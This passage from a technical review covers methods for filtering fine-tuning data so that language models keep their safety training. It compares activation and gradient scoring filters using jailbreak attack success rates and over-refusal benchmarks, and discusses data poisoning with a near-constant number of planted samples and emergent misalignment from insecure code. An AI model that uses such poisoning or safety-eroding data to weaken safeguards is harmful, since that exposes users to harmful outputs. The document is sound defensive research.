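To choose a layer, the method then calculates, for each one, what share of the activations' variation along v_l lies between the two kinds of response rather than within each kind. A share near 1 means that the layer separates compliance from refusal cleanly. The best layer was 14 for Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B.

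An example's score is its projection shift at that layer:

shift = [h(training response) − h(model's own response)] · v

where v has length one. If the model would already answer in much the same way, the shift is close to zero. A large positive shift means that the training response is more compliant than the model's own, and the method assumes that training on it will move the model that way.

Generating the model's own response to every prompt would be slow, so the method uses the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. To check this shortcut, the researchers compared average shifts with GPT-4's compliance ratings across several datasets and found correlations above 0.9. But they had paired the prompts with both acceptances and refusals, which for Alpaca and Dolly were stock phrases such as "I cannot comply with that". Telling an acceptance from a refusal is easier than ranking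 thousands of ordinary answers, nearly all of which comply.

The method can find subsets of the same dataset that affect safety very differently. Llama3-8B's ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, was 91.0% after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the largest shifts, 37.0% after training on 1,000 random examples, and 2.0% after training on the 1,000 with the smallest shifts. The largest shifts tended to come from long answers to open-ended questions, and the smallest from classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage.

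Some of the high-scoring Dolly examples were not entirely innocent, such as one that explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. This may be why Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe content, also did well on Dolly, where its top 1,000 examples gave an ASR of 82.5%. On Alpaca, its top 1,000 gave only 43.8%, compared with 36.8% for random examples.

### Filtering samples of 10,000 examples

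A more realistic test is to filter a dataset and train on what remains. *DataShield* drew 10,000 examples from each of Alpaca and Dolly and removed the 20% with the highest scores. The table gives ASR on DirectHarm4. LARF is an earlier activation method that chooses its layer by varying the strength of activations and observing how the model's answers change.

| Target model and pool | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 | Two-anchor gradients | LARF | Projection shift |
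|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 17.75 | 15.00 | 14.25 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 52.00 | 39.50 | 32.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 60.25 | 34.75 | 26.75 |
| Llama3-8B, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 78.50 | 62.50 | 60.00 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 71.50 | 50.25 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 56.50 | 52.25 | 51.25 |

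Projection shift had the lowest ASR in every row, but its lead over LARF was often small. It also left some models too unsafe to deploy. Llama3-8B answered 60% of the harmful requests after training on the filtered Dolly sample, compared with 12.75% before any fine-tuning.

The experiment had no control that removed a random 20% of the examples, so these figures don't show how much of the safety gain came from choosing which examples to remove. On Alpaca, GradSafe, a weaker gradient method that removed the same number of examples, lowered ASR by 2 to 6 points, while projection shift lowered it by 9.5 to 35 points. This suggests that most of projection shift's improvement came from the choice of examples rather than the smaller dataset.

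The published results also contain what look like copying errors. On Dolly, the two-anchor filter's scores for Llama3-8B match those of unfiltered Qwen2.5-7B on all three benchmarks, and GradSafe's scores are the same for both models. SEAL's results for its 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked examples are almost all identical too. These repeats don't affect the scores for projection shift, but they make comparisons with other methods less reliable.

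Training on Alpaca reduced the safety of Qwen2.5-7B far more than that of Llama3-8B, even though Qwen was slightly safer beforehand. Llama3.1-8B did as badly as Qwen, so the difference is not simply between model families. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. After training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, Llama3-8B had the highest ASR of the three, at 36.8% against 26.3% for each of the others. After 10,000, it had the lowest by 38 points. HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, showed the same reversal. A small trial run could therefore have identified the wrong model as the vulnerable one.

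Activation scoring remains practical for larger pools. Scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama3-8B on one GPU took half an hour with projection shift and 3.5 hours with two-anchor gradients. If time grows in proportion to the number of examples, scoring a pool the size of Tulu 3 would take about 47 hours with projection shift and 330 hours with two-anchor gradients.

### Compressing gradients

Storing gradients is a bigger obstacle than computing them. A full gradient has one number per parameter, so for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, each example's gradient takes up 2.4 gigabytes. A million examples would take up 2.4 petabytes.

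*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses gradients enough to trace the influence of training examples in datasets of up to 3.8 million examples, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. It needs up to 20 times less storage than LoGRA, the method it builds on. Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF for safety filtering and called the result SimpleLoRIF.

SimpleLoRIF's compression begins with random projection. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix. For one such layer, the gradient is a sum over the tokens of the example:

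G = Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, and δ_t describes how the loss would change if the layer's output changed. SimpleLoRIF multiplies every x_t and δ_t by fixed random matrices that shorten them to 32 numbers each. The sum is then a 32 × 32 matrix M with 1,024 entries, and SimpleLoRIF never has to build the full G. Random projection preserves dot products on average, so similar gradients tend to remain similar.

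The method then approximates M by its strongest single component, the product of two vectors:

M ≈ u vᵀ

Storing u and v takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. This works if one component accounts for most of an example's gradient in a layer, and Li and colleagues' method relies on gradients having such a simple structure. The similarity of two examples is then

Σ_l (u_l · u′_l)(v_l · v′_l)

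summed over layers.

Finally, SimpleLoRIF uses only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. The example still passes through all the blocks, but the backward pass can stop after four. The table shows the storage for a million examples with Qwen 3 0.6B, assuming 28 blocks, seven linear layers in each and four bytes per number.

| What is stored | Numbers per example | A million examples |
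|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 600,000,000 | 2.4 petabytes |
| 32 × 32 matrices, all blocks | 200,704 | 803 gigabytes |
| Two vectors per layer, all blocks | 12,544 | 50 gigabytes |
| 32 × 32 matrices, last four blocks | 28,672 | 115 gigabytes |
| Two vectors per layer, last four blocks | 1,792 | 7.2 gigabytes |

At 7.2 gigabytes per million examples, even 100 million would fit on an ordinary disk.

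The choice of the last four blocks is based on a test with maths problems rather than safety data, in which Reddy and colleagues checked whether gradient similarity predicted which new problems a model would solve after training. Using two blocks gave a score of 0.65 and using four gave 0.684, where 0.5 is chance. Using six or eight improved the score little. The safety signal could be strongest in other blocks. In the *DataShield* experiments, the layers that best separated compliance from refusal were near the middle of the network. The last four blocks could still be useful for safety, since their gradients also depend on what the earlier blocks compute.

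SimpleLoRIF also drops LoRIF's correction for curvature, which accounts for how quickly the loss changes in different directions. Reddy and colleagues argue that they need only a ranking of the examples, not an exact estimate of each one's influence. But the correction can also change the ranking, so the case for dropping it depends on how well the filter works.

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to make SafeTulu, a filtered version of Tulu 3. Their reference set was 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They grouped these responses into clusters and scored each of Tulu 3's 939,343 examples against its closest cluster. Scoring with Qwen 3 0.6B took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores, or about 188,000.

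They then trained models from three families, along with a larger Llama, and compared SafeTulu with four alternatives:

- the whole dataset
- a random 80% of it
- the 80% that Qwen 3 8B rated safest from the text alone
- the 80% left by their implementation of He and colleagues' two-anchor method

They trained every combination with three random seeds. They attacked each model with strings that GCG optimised over 500 steps for each request, and with ActorBreaker conversations written by another model. An ActorBreaker attack counted as successful if any answer in the conversation was unsafe. Each cell gives the average ASR for GCG first, then for ActorBreaker.

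| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 42.7 | 48.3 / 47.0 | 11.7 / 41.7 |
| Random 80% | 52.0 / 41.7 | 40.0 / 43.3 | 48.0 / 46.0 | 9.7 / 43.7 |
| Text rating | 47.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 45.7 | 8.7 / 43.3 |
| Two-anchor gradients | 46.3 / 42.0 | 35.3 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 46.7 | 9.3 / 41.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 39.7 | 41.3 / 43.3 | 7.0 / 37.7 |

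SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate in all eight comparisons. The reduction of up to 22% that Reddy and colleagues highlight is relative, with GCG's success rate on Qwen falling from 47.7% to 37.0%.

On ActorBreaker, the safety gains were between 2.7 and 6.0 points. Each gain is only about two standard errors, and those errors are rough estimates from three seeds. The effect is probably real, since all four models improved, but more than a third of these attacks still succeeded against each model with SafeTulu.

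The two-anchor method performed much worse than in He and colleagues' small experiments. Compared with random removal, it lowered GCG's success rate by 5.7 points on Qwen and 4.7 on the small Llama, but it made almost no difference on the larger Llama and did slightly worse on Olmo. On ActorBreaker, it helped only the larger Llama, by 2.4 points. A method can find the 100 most damaging examples in a dataset and still choose poorly which fifth to remove, because most of that fifth has less extreme scores.

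SafeTulu's success is a little surprising because it uses only a harmful anchor, which failed for He and colleagues. However, it also uses the whole response instead of ten tokens, thousands of reference examples instead of ten, and clusters instead of one average. Reddy and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

### Over-refusal and other abilities

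Some of the gain may come from extra caution. Reddy and colleagues measured over-refusal with ORBench, a set of harmless requests that can look harmful.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 65.3 | 70.9 | 49.5 | 68.6 |
| Random 80% | 69.7 | 61.6 | 47.7 | 63.8 |
| SafeTulu | 65.1 | 67.1 | 51.1 | 66.5 |

Compared with random removal, SafeTulu increased over-refusal on three of the four models, but only the 5.5-point rise on the small Llama is clearly larger than the noise. On Qwen, where the safety gain was largest, over-refusal fell by 4.6 points, so greater caution cannot fully explain the safety gains.

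SafeTulu did little harm to other abilities. Compared with random removal, it scored 5.3 points higher on GSM8K for Qwen and within one point for the other models. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, also changed little, but the three small models scored just 14% to 22% on it, so their scores had little room to fall.

### What the filter removed

The text-rating baseline was weaker than it appears. Qwen 3 8B gave each example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at the cutoff at random. This filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets, covering maths, code, tables and science. A random draw among examples with the same score would produce such similar rates. If that is what happened, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above the tie, and roughly three-quarters of the removals were random.

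Results for other removal fractions support this explanation. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 10% of the dataset gave a GCG success rate of 35.0% with text ratings and 33.7% with gradients, a difference within the noise. With 20% removed, the rates were 39.0% and 30.3%. Gradients therefore seem to help most once all the examples flagged by the text ratings have been removed. Removing 40% by gradients raised the rate to 39.0%, slightly above the 38.0% for the whole dataset.

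Gradient scores varied much more between similar-looking subsets. SimpleLoRIF removed 7.9% of one maths collection and 19.4% of another. In the first, removed examples were more likely to contain a Python error message. Elsewhere, the filter tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and keep longer calculus problems. Reddy and colleagues say direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance, but call these patterns suggestive. Nobody has yet, for instance, removed only the examples with error messages and measured the effect on safety.

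These patterns also don't match those from projection shift. SimpleLoRIF removed shorter responses in six of eleven major subsets and longer ones in only two, whereas the Dolly examples with the largest projection shifts were unusually long. The pools and models differ, but there is no evidence yet that the two kinds of score identify the same examples.

SimpleLoRIF also removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, the collections in Tulu 3 meant mainly to make models safer. They account for about a tenth of the dataset and a fifth of the removals. Some of the removed examples are plain refusals. SimpleLoRIF may remove them because it has no safe anchor, and a refusal and a harmful answer to similar requests share a subject. If so, keeping the refusals might improve SafeTulu further.

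### Random selection in larger pools

The SafeTulu experiment shows that a gradient filter can work on nearly a million examples, but it doesn't show how the gain changes as a pool grows. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, but they measured only capability, not safety.

Ivison and colleagues gathered 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tulu 2, an earlier instruction dataset, and drew a smaller pool of 200,000 from them. They used every method to select 10,000 examples from each pool for each of seven tasks, including maths, coding and general conversation. They then trained Llama 2 7B on each selection. The table gives the average score across the tasks.

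| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| How little the question helps predict the answer | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity in a large embedding model (NV) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity in a small embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity in the target model's activations (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |
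| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 44.2 | Not run |

Four of the seven methods did worse with the larger pool, and three of those scored below random selection. RDS+, which compares averaged activations with examples of the target task, gained 4.1 points. LESS, the gradient method that He and colleagues adapted, came second on the small pool, but it required too much computation for Ivison and colleagues to run on the large one. By their formulas, it needs 4.5 times as much computation as RDS+ to score a pool.

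A larger pool helps when the score is good, but it can hurt when the score rates odd examples too highly, because the selection becomes more extreme. Taking 10,000 examples keeps 5% of the small pool but only 0.17% of the large one. The larger pool also contains more odd examples, and with such a score they fill the top of the ranking.

When the selected set was larger, the advantage over random selection was smaller. RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 9.4 points when it chose 10,000 examples for each task from the 5.8 million, and by 3.4 points when it chose a single set of 326,000 for all the tasks. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.1 after training on 939,000 examples that RDS+ chose from the 4.8 million in the sources of Tulu 3, compared with 74.7 for random selection. The tasks and models changed along with the size of the selection, but the advantage should shrink somewhat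 anyway, because two selections that each keep much of a pool will overlap.

The choice of reference examples also mattered more with the Tulu 3 pool than with the Tulu 2 pool. Ivison and colleagues kept the same scoring method but replaced the task examples with prompts from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. With the Tulu 2 pool, the average score hardly changed (50.4 against 50.9). With the Tulu 3 pool, it fell to 67.3, more than seven points below random selection.

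The results are most worrying for safety filters that keep a small, fixed number of top-ranked examples, as in the *DataShield* tests with 1,000. SafeTulu instead kept 80% of its pool. Keeping the same percentage of a larger pool with a similar mix of data is no more selective, so that cause of failure should matter less.

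## Where to cut, and what a filter misses as the dataset grows

Removing the same percentage of a larger pool only makes sense if about the same share of the new data is bad. Suppose 5% of the examples in a source degrade safety, and a developer removes the worst 5% using a selector that ranks them perfectly. If 20% of a new source is bad, this rule leaves three-quarters of the bad examples in place. If only 1% is bad, it removes four good examples for every bad one. *DataShield*, for instance, removed 20% from both Alpaca and Dolly, and the models trained on the rest of Dolly were much less safe than those trained on the rest of Alpaca.

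Ranking all the sources together helps, because the cut then falls more heavily on the worse ones, as SafeTulu's 20% cut did. But the total cut is still fixed, so when a developer adds a bad source, its examples fill the top of the ranking, and the filter keeps some examples from the older sources that it used to remove.

### Setting a threshold

The alternative is to remove every example that scores above a threshold. The number removed then depends on how much harmful data there is, provided that a given score means the same thing in every source.

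Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used a threshold in an early filter called SAFT. It takes the model's activations for every example in the pool, subtracts their average, and finds the direction v along which they vary most. An example with centred activations z gets the score

s = ⟨z, v⟩²

and SAFT removes it if s exceeds the threshold. (A version with several directions averages their scores.) Choi and colleagues set the threshold with 100 labelled examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with harm labels.

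SAFT worked less well on Anthropic's HH dialogues than on BeaverTails. On pools from BeaverTails, it lowered the share of harmful answers by 16% to 24% relative to random removal. When Choi and colleagues kept the same labelled examples but trained on 3,000 HH dialogues, the reduction was about 9%, from 16.3% to 14.8%.

The share of harmless prompts that a filter wrongly removes can also vary widely between sources. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that flags prompts whose activations are close enough to a direction associated with refusal. The filter caught at least 99.9% of the harmful prompts in each of four mixed datasets. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless prompts in a set of news articles, 2.3% in a set of maths problems and 23% in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A large instruction dataset is more like AlpacaEval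 than like the news articles.

SAFT has two further problems when harmful examples are rare. If 30% of the pool is harmful, 100 random examples include about 30 harmful ones to set the threshold with. At 1%, they include about one. The direction v also becomes less reliable. If the average activations of harmful and harmless examples differ by Δ, and p is the harmful share, this difference adds

p(1 − p)Δ²

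to the variation along the line between the two averages. That is 0.21Δ² at 30% and 0.0099Δ² at 1%, or 21 times less. In a varied pool with few harmful examples, the direction of greatest variation is more likely to reflect language, format or subject.

*GradShield* sets the cutoff separately for each dataset. It first trains the model on all the data, and filters only if testing shows the model is unsafe. To filter, it checks whether two overlapping bell curves fit the examples' gradient scores much better than one. If they do, it puts the cutoff between the two curves. It then trains on the remaining data and tests the model again, removing more data if the model is still unsafe and restoring some if the model has become too poor at its task.

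The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on 1,000 examples, some of them openly harmful.

| Harmful share | No filter | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 1 | Not needed |
| 30% | 98 | 2 | Not needed |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70% | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

The method works well across very different shares of harmful data, but 10% is already high for an ordinary dataset. At 1%, the second curve might be too small to detect. The procedure also takes a lot of compute on large datasets, because scoring takes about as long as one pass of training and every round requires another full training run.

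### What gets through

Even with a good threshold, a filter makes errors, and their number grows with the pool. Consider a hypothetical pool of 100,000 examples, of which 1% are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful examples and wrongly removes 10% of the rest would miss 50 harmful examples and discard 9,900 good ones.

The harmful share of what remains is

p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

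where p is the original harmful share, m is the fraction of harmful examples that the filter misses, and f is the fraction of good examples that it removes. Here that is about 0.06%. The size of the pool doesn't appear in the formula, so with a million examples of the same kind the share stays the same while both kinds of error grow tenfold.

| | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples, stricter cutoff |
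|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful examples missed | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Good examples discarded | 9,900 | 99,000 | About 359,000 |
| Harmful share of what remains | 0.056% | 0.056% | 0.008% |

The last column shows how much good data must be discarded to keep the number of missed examples at 50, which means catching 99.5% of the harmful ones. The calculation assumes that harmful and good examples have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width. Based on the original error rates, the centres of the two distributions are then 2.93 standard deviations apart, and catching 99.5% of the harmful examples means discarding 36% of the good data.

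Because harmful examples are rare, 91% of what the filter removes is good data. A threshold therefore spares little data when the source is very clean. This filter would remove 10% of a source with no harmful examples, compared with 10.85% of the original pool.

It is also hard to check how many harmful examples remain. After filtering, about one example in 1,800 is harmful, so a developer would have to label roughly 18,000 random examples to find ten.

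### Does harm follow the share or the count?

A filter that is good enough for 100,000 examples is also good enough for a million if the damage depends on the harmful share of the training data. If the damage depends on the number of harmful examples instead, the larger run needs a filter with a tenth of the miss rate.

A simple model shows how either could be true. Let d be the distance that training has moved the model towards answering harmful requests. Each harmful example adds a to d, and each training example of any kind pulls the model back by a small fraction b of d. After N examples, d is on average

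d = a·p·[1 − (1 − b)^N] / b

When N is much smaller than 1/b, d is close to a·p·N, where p·N is the number of harmful examples. When N is much larger, d levels off at a·p/b, which depends only on the share of harmful examples. If other training never pulls the model back, b is zero and only the number matters. Real training is more complicated, but the formula suggests that whether the number or the share matters could depend on the size of the pool and the kind of harm.

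Choi and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in 3,000-example pools from BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that a moderation model classified as harmful.

| Harmful share of the pool | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 35.2 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Random removal | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| SAFT | 27.6 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

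Tripling the harmful examples from 300 to 900 raised the share of harmful answers by only 5.7 points. When Choi and colleagues removed every example labelled harmful from the 30% pool, 32.0% of the model's answers were still harmful. SAFT did slightly better, at 29.6%, although it caught only 59% of the examples labelled harmful in their accuracy tests. At that rate, about 18% of the data it kept would have been labelled harmful. Choi and colleagues suggest that SAFT also removes examples with benign labels that weaken safety. If so, counting errors against the labels doesn't fully measure how well a filter protects safety.

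Since every pool had 3,000 examples, the share and the count rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Ham and colleagues varied both. They fine-tuned a Llama3-8B model, which they had aligned themselves, on a mix of openly harmful BeaverTails examples and school maths problems. The table orders their unfiltered results by the number of harmful examples.

| Harmful examples | Pool size | Harmful share | Harmful answers (%) |
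|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 16.2 |
| 150 | 1,500 | 10% | 38.7 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 55.7 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 63.2 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 57.3 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 71.3 |

With harmful examples fixed at 10% of the pool, harmful answers almost quadrupled as the pool grew, so the share of harmful examples can't be the whole explanation. Their number explains the results better but not fully, since 250 harmful examples in the larger pool did more damage than 300 in the smaller one. Longer training may have contributed, though it had little effect on its own. When Ham and colleagues removed the harmful examples with a well-matched classifier, the model trained on what remained of the 2,500-example pool gave harmful answers only 4.4% of the time.

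The damage from a given number of harmful examples also depends on the starting model. When Ham and colleagues had aligned the model with 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, the same 100 harmful examples in a pool of 1,000 made 48.1% of its answers harmful. The kind of harmful example matters at least as much. In the *GradShield* experiments, adding 100 direct answers to harmful questions to 1,000 dialogue summaries gave an ASR of 98%. Adding 100 examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data instead gave 16%.

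Other experiments used harmful shares too high to show the effect of the few harmful examples that remain after filtering. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness score of 72.7 when 5% of its training data was harmful and 82.0 when half was, so most of the damage was already present at the lowest share tested. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning gave high attack success rates at every harmful share from 1% to 9%. All of these shares are well above the 0.06% left by the filter in the invented example.

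Extrapolating to such low shares is risky because misbehaviour may not change smoothly with the share of bad data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On average, misbehaviour in certain contexts rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share, and on others it appeared suddenly above a threshold. Diluting bad data can also hide the problem from tests that don't include the contexts that trigger it.

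A model can change internally before it misbehaves. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples with varying shares of incorrect answers. Broader misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was already more active when 5% of the answers were incorrect.

### Planted and ordinary data

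The best-known evidence that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the dataset comes from deliberate attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. If ordinary safety-degrading data behave the same way, missing 500 examples in a million is much worse than missing 50 in 100,000. Reddy and colleagues cite this finding to argue that filters matter more as datasets grow, but they point out that nobody planted the safety-degrading examples they found in Tulu 3.

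Planted examples are likely to affect a model differently from ordinary safety-degrading ones. An attacker can make every planted example teach the same behaviour, and can choose a behaviour so unusual that no other data counteract it. In the simple model, b is then close to zero, and the effect depends on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the dataset. Ordinary safety-degrading examples are more varied, and each probably has a weaker effect. The dataset also contains other examples that affect the same behaviour, including refusals, so b should be larger and the share should matter more. The harmful examples that Ham and colleagues mixed into maths problems are closer to planted data in this respect, so we can infer less from their results about an ordinary instruction dataset.

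With ordinary data, it may not be possible to say which examples to count as harmful. *Position* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions in 5.9% of coherent responses, and models fine-tuned on scatological preferences did so in 4.5%. Neither dataset contained malicious content, yet these rates are comparable to some reported for models trained on malicious data. If harm comes from a shift in the whole dataset, a filter that looks for individual bad examples may miss it, however large or small the dataset is.

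An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying the pool size and the number of bad examples independently. Each cell in this possible design gives the fraction of the pool that is bad examples.

| Pool size | 50 bad examples | 500 bad examples | 5,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the damage depends on the number of bad examples, it should be about the same down each column. If it depends on their share of the data, it should be about the same in cells with the same percentage, such as the three at 0.5%. Each pool size also needs a run without the bad examples, to subtract the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does by itself. Every run should make a single pass through its data, so that the model sees each bad example once.

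Researchers would need to run the experiment twice, once with openly harmful examples and once with harmless-looking examples from an ordinary dataset that have already proved damaging in small runs. The damage could depend on the number of examples when they are openly harmful, and on their share of the data when they look harmless. A developer could then tolerate missing more of the harmless-looking examples as the pool grows, but would still need a stricter filter for the openly harmful ones.

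## Choosing data with one model and training another

Scoring a large pool with a large model takes a lot of compute, and each new target model would need its own scores. With selector transfer, a developer instead scores the pool once with a small model and uses those scores to choose data for any target. This only works if the examples the small model flags are the ones that damage the target.

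### When two models make the same cut

For filtering, a scoring model only has to put the right examples on each side of the cutoff. It doesn't have to predict how much each one will harm the target model. The table shows how much each of six invented examples would raise the target model's ASR. The developer can remove two of them.

| Invented example | Harm to the target (points) | Rank by harm | Rank from scoring model X | Rank from scoring model Y |
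|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Model X ranks every example incorrectly but still removes A and B, the best possible choice. Model Y ranks four of the six correctly but removes A and C, so the target trains on B. The Spearman rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Model X scores only 0.37, while Model Y scores 0.94.

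If the examples' harms simply add together, the extra harm from a wrong cut is the harm of the examples wrongly kept minus the harm of those wrongly removed. For Y, that is 7 − 3 = 4 points. If B and C had been almost equally harmful, swapping them would hardly have mattered.

A ranking as odd as X's is unlikely in a large pool, so the overall correlation is a better guide there. The next table shows how many removed examples two models would share if their scores followed a joint normal distribution.

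| Correlation between the two models' scores | Shared removals when each removes 20% | Shared removals when each removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 13% |
| 0 | 20% | 1% |

Data selection should transfer better between models when the filter removes a fifth of the pool than when it picks out a few extreme examples. When the two models' scores are highly correlated, most of their disagreements involve examples near the cutoff, where mistakes matter less.

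A good ranking is not enough for some uses of the scores. Re-weighting also depends on the size of each score. Filtering may require removing different amounts of data for two target models, even if the ranking is the same for both. In the *DataShield* experiments, the same Alpaca sample damaged some models far more than others, so removing enough data for one model could leave another unsafe.

### SEAL's transfer test

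Shen and colleagues tested transfer by training SEAL's selector with two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Phi-3-mini, and using each selector to choose data for Merlinite-7B. They used the mixed pool of general instructions and red-teaming exchanges. Each safety figure is a model's win rate against a model trained on the whole pool, minus 50 percentage points, averaged over the HH dialogues and the harmful requests in HEx-PHI.

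| Selector | Share kept | Safety | Safety compared with random choice | General instructions | Hours for selection and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 80% | 15.7 | +10.7 | 4.8 | 27 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80% | 19.1 | +14.1 | 5.8 | 33 |
| Random | 80% | 5.0 | | 5.0 | 13 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 20% | 14.5 | −0.7 | 4.7 | 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 20% | 14.2 | −1.0 | 3.3 | 23 |
| Random | 20% | 15.2 | | 2.9 | 3 |

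Both selectors clearly beat random choice when 80% of the pool was kept. At 20%, neither made any measurable difference to safety, although each took at least 14 hours to train. Their only advantage at 20% was on general instructions, where they beat random choice by 1.8 and 0.4 points.

The likely reason is that random selection had already prevented most of the damage. A random fifth of the pool contains about 4,400 of the 22,000 red-teaming exchanges, so the proportion of unsafe data is unchanged, but training on it takes only about 1,050 steps instead of 5,250. Shen and colleagues report that models trained on 20% to 80% of the pool with SEAL were almost as safe as the model before fine-tuning. If a model trained on a random fifth is just as safe, a selector can't improve on it much.

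The results at 80% show that a selector can still be useful after transfer, but not how much less useful it becomes. Measuring that would have required a selector trained with Merlinite itself, which Shen and colleagues didn't train.

A selector can also help another model more than the one that produced it. When Shen and colleagues selected data with Pythia, training on it gave a safety win rate 3.5 points higher than random selection did for Pythia, and 10.7 points higher for Merlinite. The comparison is rough, because the two win rates use different reference models and Pythia started with weaker alignment. But it fits the ranking condition, since the same ranking can have effects of very different sizes on different models.

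Shen and colleagues attribute the transfer to the "universal merits" of safe, high-quality data, which they say should benefit any model. This is plausible for the pool on which they tested transfer, because its unsafe examples came from a separate source and two quite different models could easily agree on them. They didn't test transfer on their benign pool, where the selector had little effect on safety even when the same model selected the data and was trained on it.

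### Gradient scores across model families

SafeTulu is a harder test because Tulu 3 contains few openly harmful examples. Selecting data with scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model made all four target models safer, including Olmo and a Llama model 13 times the Qwen model's size. But Reddy and colleagues found much weaker transfer in the insecure-code experiment described earlier.

They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their average gradient similarity to harmful answers from Qwen or Mistral, and repeated the test with both models as they were before training on insecure code. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. The last column converts the AUC into the percentage of insecure examples in the top-scoring fifth, assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal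 width. Random selection would give 50%.

| Scoring model | Source of the harmful answers | AUC | Insecure share of the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after insecure code | Mistral | 0.865 | 93% |
| Mistral, after insecure code | Qwen | 0.832 | 89% |
| Qwen, after insecure code | Qwen | 0.604 | 63% |
| Qwen, after insecure code | Mistral | 0.247 | 19% |
| Mistral, before | Mistral | 0.431 | 41% |
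| Mistral, before | Qwen | 0.502 | 50% |
| Qwen, before | Qwen | 0.552 | 56% |
| Qwen, before | Mistral | 0.535 | 54% |

At an AUC of 0.247, four-fifths of what the filter removed would be secure code, so filtering would raise the share of insecure code in the remaining data. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.753, which is better than Qwen achieved with its own answers. Qwen's gradients can therefore distinguish the two kinds of code, but secure code tends to score as more similar to Mistral's answers than insecure code does. A developer would need labelled examples to discover this.

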